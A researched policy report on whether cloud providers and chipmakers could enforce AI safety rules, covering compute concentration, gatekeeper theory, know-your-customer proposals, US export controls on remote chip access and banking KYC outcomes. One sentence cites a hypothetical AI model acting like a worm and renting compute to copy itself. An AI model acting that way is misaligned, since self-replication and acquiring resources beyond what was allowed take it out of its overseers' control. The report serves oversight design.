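# Cloud providers and chipmakers as enforcers of AI safety requirements

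## Why compute owners are candidates for enforcement

AI companies train and run their models on specialized chips in large data centers. A handful of firms make or own most of this processing power, which the industry calls compute. Some researchers, companies and lawmakers want these firms to supply compute only to customers who meet safety, security or reporting requirements, much as banks must verify a customer's identity before opening an account. A cloud company would then do part of a regulator's work by checking its customers' identities, tracking how much compute they use, asking for proof that they have followed the rules, and cutting off those who have not.

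Whether cloud providers and chipmakers could enforce AI safety requirements depends on how few of them there are and on whether the law can sensibly hold them responsible for what their customers do.

### From chip to training run

Nvidia designs the AI chips that most large data center owners rely on. Google, Amazon, AMD and the Chinese company Huawei design others. Most designers own no factories and send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for other firms. The main foundry for the most advanced AI chips is TSMC in Taiwan. A data center owner buys the finished chips by the tens of thousands and adds power, cooling and network connections. An owner that supplies this computing power to others, or to its own AI division, is a compute provider. Outside customers sign a cloud contract and run their own software on the machines over the internet. The most demanding job is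 usually a training run, the computation that produces a model or substantially improves one. Engineers measure its size in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers.

OpenAI's staff, for example, worked in San Francisco but trained GPT-4 on a machine west of Des Moines, Iowa, that Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use. According to Microsoft's *Governing AI* (2023), the machine held more than 10,000 advanced graphics processors, the type of chip that does most AI computation.

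Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI chips, estimates that five hyperscalers (the largest compute providers), Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. The estimate misses some chips, so the true share may differ by a few points. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reports that Google alone holds around a quarter of all compute sold since 2022, and that about three quarters of Google's holding consists of chips it designed itself. The other hyperscalers depend mainly on Nvidia, which also depends on them for revenue. According to Nvidia disclosures collected by Epoch AI, four or five customers bring in about half of the company's data center revenue.

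The market for rented computing is also concentrated. CRN's *Cloud Market Share Q2 2026* reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google received 67 percent of business spending on cloud infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, though that figure covers ordinary business computing as well as AI.

The customers of most interest are the frontier labs, which develop the most capable models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives compute estimates for five of them, in units of one Nvidia H100, a standard data center chip.

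| Lab | Compute in use, December 2025 (90% interval), millions of H100s | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 (1.25–2.19) | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 (1.01–2.55) | Mostly the parent company's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 (0.84–1.72) | Almost all rented |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 (0.61–1.64) | Mostly the parent company's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 (0.55–0.70) | Mostly the parent company's |

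On the middle estimates, OpenAI and Anthropic account for a little under half of the total. They rent compute from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, so an outside supplier could refuse to serve them. For the rest, the lab's own parent company would have to refuse.

The division between labs that rent computing power and companies that own it is shifting. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to customers including Anthropic and Google. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both shown interest in owning hardware. Anthropic planned to buy a large number of Google's chips in 2026. *Cloud Market Share Q3* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Anthropic and SpaceX entered the market researcher Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud infrastructure companies for the first time in the third quarter of 2026. Rules that treat labs as customers and cloud companies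 as suppliers may fit fewer firms each year.

### Why regulators use gatekeepers

When regulators cannot easily catch or punish a wrongdoer, they sometimes turn to a business the wrongdoer depends on. Legal scholars call such a business a gatekeeper: a private party that can prevent another's wrongdoing by withholding a service the wrongdoer needs. Accountants who refuse to certify false accounts are the classic case. The standard analysis comes from the legal scholar Reinier Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, who asked when the law should penalize people for misconduct that they neither committed nor chiefly profited from, but could have stopped. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, applied Kraakman's answer to internet companies. It has four conditions:

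1. The misconduct is serious, and no penalty that the state can realistically impose on the wrongdoer will deter it.
2. The gatekeeper's private reasons to intervene are missing or too weak.
3. The gatekeeper can and will stop the misconduct reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever other suppliers are available.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

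Kraakman also took into account the harm to innocent customers, whose dealings with the gatekeeper become slower and less trusting. These conditions are a fair test of any scheme that enlists compute owners, and an initial check against them gives mixed results.

The argument for gatekeepers depends partly on whether direct penalties can deter offenders. According to *Individuals as Gatekeepers Against Data Misuse* (Hu 2021), direct penalties fail when the state cannot identify or locate the offender, when the offender is abroad, or when it has too few assets to pay. Established companies, by contrast, have reputations to lose, money to seize and employees who may report them. The five labs in the table are among the easiest companies to find, so this part of the argument is weakest for the customers who use the most compute and much stronger for a developer that hides behind a shell company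 or operates outside the regulator's jurisdiction.

Fining AI labs directly may not be enough, for two reasons. First, a model could conceivably cause more damage than any lab could pay for, in which case the threat of a fine deters too little even when the lab is rich and well known. Second, a penalty works only if somebody discovers the violation. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) points out that governments often rely on AI companies to report on themselves, while those companies have growing reasons to obscure the results. The second reason seems stronger because it doesn't assume a catastrophe, but it only supports requiring cloud companies to provide independent evidence, not requiring them to cut anyone off.

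A cloud company already has good commercial reasons to secure its buildings and protect customers' data, but it has little commercial reason to turn away a customer whose model might harm other people, because it is paid for the computing and bears little of the harm. Several providers have also invested in or partnered with the labs they supply.

The concentration of compute affects how reliably its owners could enforce safety requirements. If the five hyperscalers all refused a customer, 71 percent of the world's AI compute would be closed to it. If only one refused, the customer could try the other four. The remaining 29 percent might also be available, since Epoch AI finds that the top labs leave a lot of the world's AI compute to other users. A refused customer would still have to find many thousands of chips together. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that training a large model required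 chips in the same physical location, which limits the choice of supplier, but advances in engineering may change that requirement.

Zittrain's history of online copyright enforcement shows how control through central companies can fail. Courts and legislatures could press the early online services into policing copyright because files passed through central companies. Later file-sharing software did not need a central company, and a court victory over one distributor, Grokster, made no practical difference to the sharing. Zittrain expected regulators to next ask software authors to build products that could be recalled or modified after users had them. Proposals for chips that the maker can still control after sale use the same approach.

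Compute providers can monitor their customers more cheaply than most gatekeepers can, because they already meter usage for billing and few customers ever rent at the scale of a frontier lab. Heim and colleagues judged that a provider could probably use this data to tell a large training run from other computing jobs and estimate how much compute it used. But without seeing the customer's code and data, the provider could not learn what data went into the model or whether the developer had tested it for dangerous capabilities.

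A scheme could meet all four conditions and still be a poor choice. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) argues that penalties on gatekeepers make sense only if adding them to penalties on the wrongdoing firm and its staff deters misconduct more cost-effectively than the alternatives. That is hard to show in any industry. For AI, the obvious alternative is to put inspectors inside five labs. Enlisting compute owners has to add something to that, most likely a second source of evidence about known labs and a chance of noticing unknown ones.

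### A hyperscaler asks for part of the job

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Congress to require licenses for the most capable AI models. A week later Microsoft, then OpenAI's main supplier of compute, endorsed the idea and proposed that data center operators like itself should need licenses too. It argued that effective enforcement would have to reach the data centers where developers build and run these models. To get a license, an operator would have to meet standards for cybersecurity, physical security and safety design, and possibly show that it complied with export controls.

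Microsoft adapted the "know your customer" (KYC) rules from banking, which require a bank to verify identities, assess risks and watch for suspicious transactions. It proposed three duties, covering cloud, customer and content, and not all of them would fall on cloud companies. Model developers would have to "know the cloud" by using only licensed data centers. In sensitive uses, the company that dealt directly with the customer would have to know that customer, whether it was the lab, the maker of an application or the cloud operator. "Know the content" meant labels that tell the public when a machine has made a video or a recording.

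The heavier duties for cloud companies came with the data center license. Operators would guard models against theft and help enforce export controls. Microsoft also suggested requiring them to report to a regulator any use of compute that looked like a large training run. For AI systems that control critical infrastructure such as power grids and water supplies, the operator would need to be able to halt the system if the application's own safeguards failed.

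Microsoft, one of the largest compute owners, volunteered for much of the enforcement role, which makes it harder for the industry to argue that the whole task is unreasonable. Under its proposal, a government agency would decide which labs may train which models, and the data center operator would help confirm that the developer held a license. Microsoft may have acted partly out of self-interest, because a licensing system costs a small data center company a larger share of its revenue. It seems to have anticipated this suspicion, since it wrote that license holders need not be hyperscalers and that a developer could qualify with its own infrastructure.

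### Four roles for a compute provider

Ten months later Heim and colleagues divided the work into four roles, which can exist separately:

- Securer: the provider protects the models on its machines. It might, for example, keep thieves from copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs in order to run the model.
- Record keeper: the provider stores basic facts about who used how much compute. After an accident, investigators could use them to trace the model back to its developer.
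- Verifier: the provider checks what a customer has declared. If a lab states that it trained several small models and no large one, the provider compares the statement with the lab's actual usage.
- Enforcer: the provider limits or withdraws compute. It might hold back the chips for a large training run until the developer proves that it has notified the government, a notification that President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

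Heim and colleagues rate shutting down a customer's account as highly feasible, because providers control the hardware and already do this. Providers can also take milder measures, such as slowing a workload or reducing the number of chips while someone investigates. Knowing when to act is harder. Heim and colleagues rightly separate verification from enforcement, because a provider may cut off a customer based on information from the police without checking anything itself, or it may discover a violation and leave the response to the authorities.

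In Zittrain's summary of Kraakman's gatekeeper types, a whistleblower reports suspected misconduct, a bouncer turns people away on simple criteria, and a chaperone watches and influences a client through a long, close relationship. A cloud company that reports large training runs acts as a whistleblower, and one that refuses unlicensed developers acts as a bouncer. Judging whether a lab is training a model safely demands more, because the company would have to act as a chaperone. Lawyers and accountants can do that because their work requires knowing the client's affairs, but cloud companies sell computing time and often promise not to access customers' data.

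### Policy, contract and statute

A duty to enforce can come from company policy, a contract or a statute, and the same refusal has different consequences under each.

Under company policy, the provider decides whom it will serve. It can act quickly, without waiting for a legislature, but it can also reverse itself when a large customer complains, and no outsider can hold it to the original decision.

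A contract can give a cloud provider some legal basis for cutting off a customer on safety grounds. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers add conditions on AI development to their terms of service. Because a cloud contract also obliges the provider to provide the service, a provider that suspends a customer without a clause permitting it may itself be in breach. But the provider can choose not to use such a clause, and a customer with enough bargaining power can negotiate it away.

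A statute, or a regulation under one, binds every provider in the jurisdiction and can penalize those that ignore violations. Refusing a customer also puts a provider at less of a commercial disadvantage when domestic rivals must refuse as well. Foreign rivals would not have to, and Heim and colleagues warn that AI development could move to countries with looser oversight. If private incentives to refuse are too weak, which is Kraakman's second condition, company policies and voluntary contract terms will tend to fail with the largest customers, leaving a statute as the only option.

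Legislators can also use contracts to enforce rules. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law article on private firms as public enforcers, describes regulators who require companies to reserve the right to inspect their business partners and to pressure or punish those that break the rules. It presents this as a promising tool for understaffed agencies, but warns that a badly designed version could give companies broad, unaccountable authority. A lab cut off under such a clause would receive a notice from its cloud provider citing the terms of service, even though the demand had come from the state.

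## Identifying who is renting the computing power

A cloud company cannot refuse an unlicensed or reckless AI developer unless it knows who its customers are. Egan and Heim pointed out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) that no US law at the time required cloud providers to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips. The United States has since adopted rules that require chip sellers and foreign data centers to find out whether a large customer belongs to a Chinese company, but none of these rules requires anyone to find out whether the customer's model is safe.

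### The Egan and Heim scheme

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require identity checks like those in banking, but only for customers who use a great deal of compute. They suggested initially setting the threshold at the amount used to train the leading models of the day, such as GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of models would have reached it. The government would review the threshold regularly, lowering it if better algorithms got the same results from less compute, or raising it if society became better at managing the risks.

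To apply the threshold, the provider would convert the chip-hours on its bills into FLOP. Nvidia rates its H100 chip at about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly 3.6 × 10^18 per hour. At that rate, a customer would need about 28 million H100-hours to reach 10^26 FLOP, the threshold the Biden administration adopted in October 2023. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, for example, 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, which would be about 14 million and 22 million hours.

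Estimating compute from billing overstates the size of a training run, because chips rarely work at their rated speed and developers also rent them for trial runs. Egan and Heim estimate that a project's total compute could be two to four times what the training itself takes. A threshold based on billing would apply to some customers too early, which seems tolerable if the only consequence is a request for documents.

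The provider would usually know about a large customer in advance, because thousands of connected chips are scarce enough that a developer has to book them and negotiate with a sales team. Egan and Heim expect most customers to be either far below the threshold or above it from the start.

Once a customer approaches the threshold, the provider would collect its incorporation papers, registered address, tax number and list of directors. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25 percent of it. It would record each owner's date of birth, nationality, home address and government identity number, and then check the information against official registries.

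Most companies already give their bank these details, so providing them again would take little extra work. A dishonest customer could still hide behind a shell company. A US rule that took effect in January 2024 required companies to report their owners to the Treasury Department, and Egan and Heim had hoped it would reduce this risk. The Treasury exempted American companies in March 2025, so providers would have to do more of the checking themselves.

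Requiring customers to be legally registered could also stop an AI system from renting machines on its own. Egan and Heim give the example of a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself.

The customer would then explain in general terms what it wanted the compute for and name anyone it planned to sublet to. The provider would watch for usage that did not match the stated purpose, such as a customer who claimed to be running a finished model but whose machines appeared to be training a new one. This is the weakest check in the scheme. Egan and Heim concede that a stated purpose is hard to verify, partly because some providers sell confidential computing, a hardware protection that hides a customer's data and code from the machine's operator. They would rely on outward signs such as the number of chip-hours and how the customer wants the chips connected.

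Providers would keep records of whom they had served or refused, and would report customers who matched a "high-risk" profile that the government had defined. Possible warning signs include:

- a name on a US sanctions or export-control list;
- owners, directors or internet addresses in a country of concern;
- large transfers of data to or from such a country;
- funding from an unclear source;
- a request for much more compute than today's leading models typically need.

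The last sign would apply to any lab, however respectable, that set out to build the largest model yet. A report based on that sign would be useful mainly as advance notice of a jump in AI capabilities. Egan and Heim count such notice among the scheme's benefits.

If a customer reached the threshold without completing the checks, the provider would end its access. The government could also order a provider to pause or stop serving anyone who broke the rules. To make providers comply, Egan and Heim propose substantial fines for deliberate violations, government spot checks and possibly rewards for employees who report their employer.

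A developer could still try to stay below the threshold by splitting a project among several accounts or companies. A provider can check whether several of its own accounts belong to the same customer. But to catch a customer who spreads the work across Amazon, Google and Oracle, the providers would have to compare customer lists, and antitrust law may restrict competitors from sharing them. Egan and Heim suggest legal protection for this sharing and the use of private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets companies find the names they have in common without revealing the rest.

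Nearly all of these checks concern identity, ownership and location. The only safety check would depend on the government turning the labs' voluntary safety commitments into law. A provider could then ask for confirmation that a customer had adopted safe development practices before giving it access. Companies that train models on their own chips would not be covered unless the government extended the scheme to in-house computing, which Egan and Heim thought would probably need a new executive order. This gap is large because Google, Meta and SpaceX supply most of the chips that their own AI labs use.

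### Early US attempts to check cloud customers

US efforts to identify cloud customers began because foreign hackers were renting American servers to attack American targets, then closing the accounts before investigators could trace them. On January 19, 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign account holders. The order, which did not mention training AI models, also allowed Commerce to restrict accounts held by particular foreigners or by people in particular countries.

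The Biden administration asked for public comments in September 2021 but did not propose a rule for more than two years. By then, Executive Order 14110, of October 30, 2023, had also told Commerce to make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models that could be useful for cyberattacks. Until Commerce set its own criteria, the order used a threshold of 10^26 operations for the training run. A separate part of the order required US companies to report their development of such powerful models, including safety test results, and required owners of very large computing clusters to report the clusters' size and location.

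On January 29, 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required every American provider of rented computing infrastructure to have a written program for identifying customers. Providers would have had to collect foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, verify the identities of those customers and their beneficial owners, and make their foreign resellers do the same. They would also have had to certify their programs to the department each year and report foreign customers' large AI training runs.

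The proposed rule was much broader than Egan and Heim's scheme. Their checks would have started at the scale of GPT-4, while its identity checks had no minimum and would have covered a foreign student renting one small server. Cloud companies and their trade associations objected to the cost and to the amount of personal data they would have to collect, since a provider would have to question all its customers to identify the foreign ones. They also argued that criminals would use stolen identities and that legitimate foreign customers would move to non-American providers. Egan and Heim had warned of a similar loss of business if the United States acted alone, but their high threshold would have limited it to a few customers.

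Commerce took comments on its 2024 proposal until April 29 of that year and had issued no final rule when President Biden left office. The trade group NetChoice had objected to Executive Order 14110 from the start, arguing that its red tape would hold back new companies. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the AI reporting duty but left his own Executive Order 13984 in place. Commerce could therefore still require identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but it has not finalized the proposal.

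California came close to requiring checks on domestic customers too. Its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024. The bill applied to operators of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. When a customer used enough compute to train one of the large models that the bill covered, the operator would have had to:

- record the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose;
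- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model;
- keep records of access and give them to the state attorney general on request;
- be able to shut down promptly everything the customer was using to train or run models.

These duties applied to customers of any nationality and were part of an AI safety bill. That made the bill the closest any American legislature had come to enlisting cloud companies in AI safety regulation. Most of the industry's opposition concerned developers' duties and liability. OpenAI argued that the federal government, not individual states, should regulate the risks of the most powerful models.

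Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that a law based on the size and cost of models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to any customer check triggered by a compute threshold. A year later, California enacted a narrower AI safety law, Senate Bill 53, without the duties on cluster operators.

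### Chip sellers begin asking about cloud customers

The rules that did take effect came through export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs those controls, has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. For years the restrictions did not cover rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces the gap to a 2009 opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was outside the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that opinion in 2014. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

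BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) gives chip sellers eleven "red flags" that a buyer may be diverting chips to a forbidden user. Some are common signs of fraud, such as a large order to a home address or a company with hardly any online presence. Others are specific to AI, such as a data center that cannot confirm that it has the power and cooling for the chips it has ordered, or a cloud company that cannot confirm that its users are headquartered outside China.

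The guidance also recommends that sellers collect attestations, which are signed statements that a requirement has been met. A cloud company would attest that it is not giving Chinese companies access to the chips for training AI models. The data center's operator would attest that the end user is authorized to operate there. BIS advises sellers to confirm these statements through a site visit or an independent auditor, and to look more closely at data centers of 10 megawatts or more.

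These steps are advice, but a company that ignores them takes a legal risk. A seller could already need a license to sell chips to a cloud company if it knew that the company would use them to train a model for a Chinese customer, and that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A seller may not "self-blind", or avoid learning the facts to escape the requirement, and a red flag in its records makes it harder to claim ignorance. But the restriction applied only to military or weapons uses, so a cloud company could rent chips to an ordinary Chinese AI developer without a license.

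In January 2026 BIS made customer screening a condition of some chip sales to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS decides case by case whether to allow sales of chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. It previously presumed that it would refuse these sales. To qualify, the exporter must submit a description of the Chinese buyer's know-your-customer procedures and a list of intended remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that the buyer will get BIS's permission before giving undisclosed users the weights of models trained on the chips.

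An independent American laboratory has to test a sample of every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter claims. The customer screening has no equivalent outside check. The exporter relies largely on what the buyer tells it, and although BIS promises to routinely confirm parts of each application, it does not commit to inspecting how the buyer screens users.

On May 31, 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exports of advanced chips to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also require a license, as they have since November 2023. A Chinese group's subsidiary in Japan, for instance, could not receive the chips without a license, but it could still rent them from a nearby data center.

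### The data center control of November 2026

BIS closed much of that gap with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule requires a license to supply advanced AI chips to a data center if the supplier has "knowledge" that the center will provide a significant volume of compute to certain companies. These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. BIS will review license applications case by case.

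In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when a company deliberately avoids the facts. For example, a seller shipping 2,000 H100s to a data center in Japan needs a license if it knows that the operator plans to rent 1,000 of them to a company in Beijing. It does not need one if it made reasonable inquiries and found no sign of a Chinese customer.

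The operator may need a license later, because export law treats a change in the use or user of a chip within a foreign country as a "transfer", which BIS can control like a shipment. If the Japanese operator signs the Beijing company as a customer a year after delivery, the operator must obtain a license before providing that much compute. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that this applies even to an owner who had no part in the original sale. Foreign-made servers with only a small share of American content are not exempt, although many other products with a small share are.

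The headquarters test covers a Chinese group's subsidiaries anywhere in the world. As written, it does not cover an independent Singapore company with Chinese founders or minority shareholders, whom Egan and Heim's 25 percent ownership test might have identified. However, BIS expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This matters because a company can move its registered headquarters much more easily than it can change its owners.

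BIS set the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), its measure of a chip's computing power. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit also applies across "linked data centers", which share resources and balance workloads as one system, even if only digital links connect them. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between buildings. The firm advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves Chinese customers from the rest, and it lists the threshold and how sites are added together as topics for industry comments.

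BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks products for online shoppers or videos for social media users. The exemption spares a large and fairly innocuous business, but it requires the operator to know what its customer is computing. A Chinese social media company might use the same type of chips for its video feed and for training a language model. The operator faces the problem that Egan and Heim identified with any stated purpose, and whether a license is required now depends on the customer's actual use.

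Data centers that were already providing this much compute to Chinese companies must obtain a license by February 17, 2027, 90 days after the rule's effective date, or "face future export restrictions". Applying by then is not enough. BIS is accepting public comments on the rule until January 19, which leaves it less than a month to make changes before the deadline. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of these earlier services contestable, and operators who relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions seem to have had good reason to think their contracts were lawful.

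The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. However, a supplier that meets reporting requirements needs no license to ship to a company if that company or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they can buy.

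According to BIS (2026), the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. This arrangement was unusual, and a Council on Foreign Relations fellow quoted in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) had never seen it before.

### How many chips 12 million TPP allows

To find a chip's TPP, BIS multiplies its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The limit is a total TPP of 12,000,000, so a customer exceeds it with the 758th H100 (12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96). For two other chips, the same calculation with their makers' ratings shows that fewer chips are needed to exceed the limit.

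| Chip | Trillions of 8-bit operations per second | TPP | Chips needed to pass the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 20,920 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 334 |

The limit is tiny for a frontier lab. OpenAI had roughly 2,300 times as much compute at the end of 2025. The 758 H100s would fill about 95 standard servers and draw around one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance recommended closer scrutiny. At 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed, which is typical for a large training run, they would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster would have needed about 100,000 H100s, at the same 16-bit rating, to meet the threshold in California's vetoed bill.

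The low limit suits BIS, which wants to restrict Chinese companies' ability to run advanced models as well as train them. It would be a poor threshold for safety checks on customers everywhere, because it would cover many universities and ordinary businesses whose models are far less advanced than frontier models.

BIS's measure, TPP, describes how fast a customer can compute at a given moment, while Egan and Heim proposed counting total computation over time. A Chinese company could rent 750 H100s for years without exceeding the BIS limit. Renting 10,000 for an afternoon would put it far over, even though it would use only a tiny fraction of the compute that goes into a frontier model. A safety regulator would care more about the total because it is a better guide to how capable the resulting model might be.

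### A test of location

The rules now in force depend on where a customer or its parent company is based. An American lab that skipped every safety test could rent a million chips without triggering the data center control, while a data center abroad would need a license to rent 758 H100s to a Chinese hospital group training a harmless diagnostic model. BIS justifies the control by citing the dangers advanced models might pose, including help with weapons and cyberattacks, but a data center can comply without learning anything about a model's capabilities or safeguards.

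The new license requirement also appears not to cover Chinese customers who rent chips in American data centers over the internet. BIS describes the control as one on overseas data centers, and a chip that an American cloud company buys and installs in Virginia has never been exported. Sanctions and the older restrictions on helping military users may still apply. Commerce's unfinished 2024 rule would have required the provider to identify these customers.

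For several years, Congress has considered closing this gap. A House bill of July 2023 would have banned remote access from China to restricted chips. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban because a provider can monitor a rented chip and cut off access at any time, while an exported chip cannot be recalled. They also expected a ban to push China toward its own chips or other suppliers.

The Remote Access Security Act is more flexible. It would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind BIS's chip rules, so that Commerce could regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology even when no chip is exported or transferred. The House passed one version in September 2024, but the Senate did not act before that Congress ended. The House passed a new version by a wide margin in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. The bill will expire unless it becomes law before the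 current Congress ends in early January 2027.

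## What customer checks in banking have achieved

Egan and Heim took the idea of checking cloud customers from banking. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and its amendments require American banks to keep records on customers and report some transactions. These reports help investigators build cases against people they already suspect, but researchers have found little evidence that the system reduces crime.

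### The duties inside a bank

The international standards come from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the Group of Seven countries founded in 1989. Member governments write its 40 recommendations into national law. FATF also lists countries that fail to apply effective safeguards and asks members to take extra care with customers from those countries. In the United States, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the Treasury Department, administers the Bank Secrecy Act.

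Checks begin when a customer opens an account. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, describes the process at 11 banks. Staff collect the customer's name, address, date of birth and tax number. If the customer is a company, they collect the same details for its beneficial owners, as US rules have required since May 2018. They also ask about the customer's business and expected account activity. A second employee looks for gaps and warning signs, and the bank then assigns a risk rating that determines how closely it will monitor the account. Higher-risk customers, such as some foreign banks, get further checks. Opening a personal account took staff about 30 minutes on average, and a business account took more than an hour.

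The bank then watches the account. Small banks depend mostly on daily transaction logs and tellers who notice odd behavior, while larger ones use software that sends alerts to investigators. A bank must generally send FinCEN a suspicious activity report when it has reason to suspect that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves a crime. It must also file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong.

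A bank is not allowed to tell a customer that it has filed a suspicious activity report, since a suspect who knew could move the money. Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026) describes a September 2026 statement in which regulators reminded banks that they may still discuss the underlying facts. For example, a bank can tell a customer that it closed an account because of suspected fraud.

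Each bank must also appoint a compliance officer, train its staff and arrange independent tests of its program. Federal examiners check the results. According to GAO, they cited about 23 percent of banks for violations each year in fiscal years 2015 to 2018, though only a small share of the violations involved weaknesses in a bank's overall program.

### How investigators use the reports

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports in one year. Most of the cash reports go unused. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) used FinCEN's access records to find that law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4 percent of the cash reports filed from 2014 through 2023. Some agencies also download the data to their own systems. With the available records from those systems included, GAO found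 that agencies had opened less than 3 percent of the ten years' reports during 2023.

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. By 2023 the equivalent amount was about $72,880. GAO calculated that an adjusted threshold would have cut the number of cash reports by at least 90 percent every year since 2014.

Criminal investigators at the IRS told FinCEN that 11.7 percent of the cases they opened in fiscal year 2025 originated from a bank report or a similar filing, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. However, 88.6 percent of their new cases had at least one filing about the main subject. Investigators therefore find filings about people they already suspect far more often than they discover suspects through filings. The 88.6 percent figure may still overstate how useful the filings are, because a legitimate business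 that handles a lot of cash will also have many of them.

Surveys of investigators are favorable but vary in quality. About 91 percent of the 1,400 users who answered FinCEN's 2025 survey found the data valuable for detecting and deterring crime. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found that only 2 to 10 percent of the people FinCEN surveyed between 2018 and 2022 responded, so satisfied users may have been overrepresented. GAO's 2020 survey is more reliable because GAO designed it to represent staff at six federal agencies. More than 72 percent of those staff had used the reports in their work from 2015 through 2018.

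None of these figures measures the effect on crime. GAO found no government-wide data on the results of money laundering investigations. The Justice Department was working toward a shared database through a drug enforcement program, but it closed the program in 2025.

Comparing countries is difficult too. Countries that comply closely with the standards tend to be rich and have little crime. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) point out that this does not prove that compliance reduces crime, because rich countries can better afford complex controls. The broadest review, *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025), found evidence that the system helps the police pursue criminal enterprises, but none that laundering has declined or become more difficult. Reuter told Maryland Today, a University of Maryland news site, that the results were "somewhere between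 disappointing and wretched".

### What the system costs and how much money it stops

GAO estimated that the 11 banks' direct costs for staff, software and outside contractors in 2018 ranged from about $14,000 at a small credit union to about $21 million at a very large bank. These costs were around 2 percent of operating expenses for the three smallest banks and 0.6 percent for the three largest. A suspicious activity report cost between $309 and $17,773, mostly for monitoring accounts and investigating alerts. The sample was too small to represent the industry. Egan and Heim cite a much broader estimate of $40.7 billion a year in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide, from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance products.

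The best-known estimate of the benefits comes from Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), whose figures are quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021). Pol estimates that authorities intercept about $3 billion of the $3 trillion that crime generates each year, or 0.1 percent. Compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion, at least a hundred times what the authorities recover.

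Pol warns that the data are poorly validated. Nobody can observe total criminal income, and existing estimates use inconsistent methods. Still, the conclusion that authorities confiscate very little does not depend on precise figures. If criminal income were half as large as estimated, authorities would still be confiscating only 0.2 percent of it.

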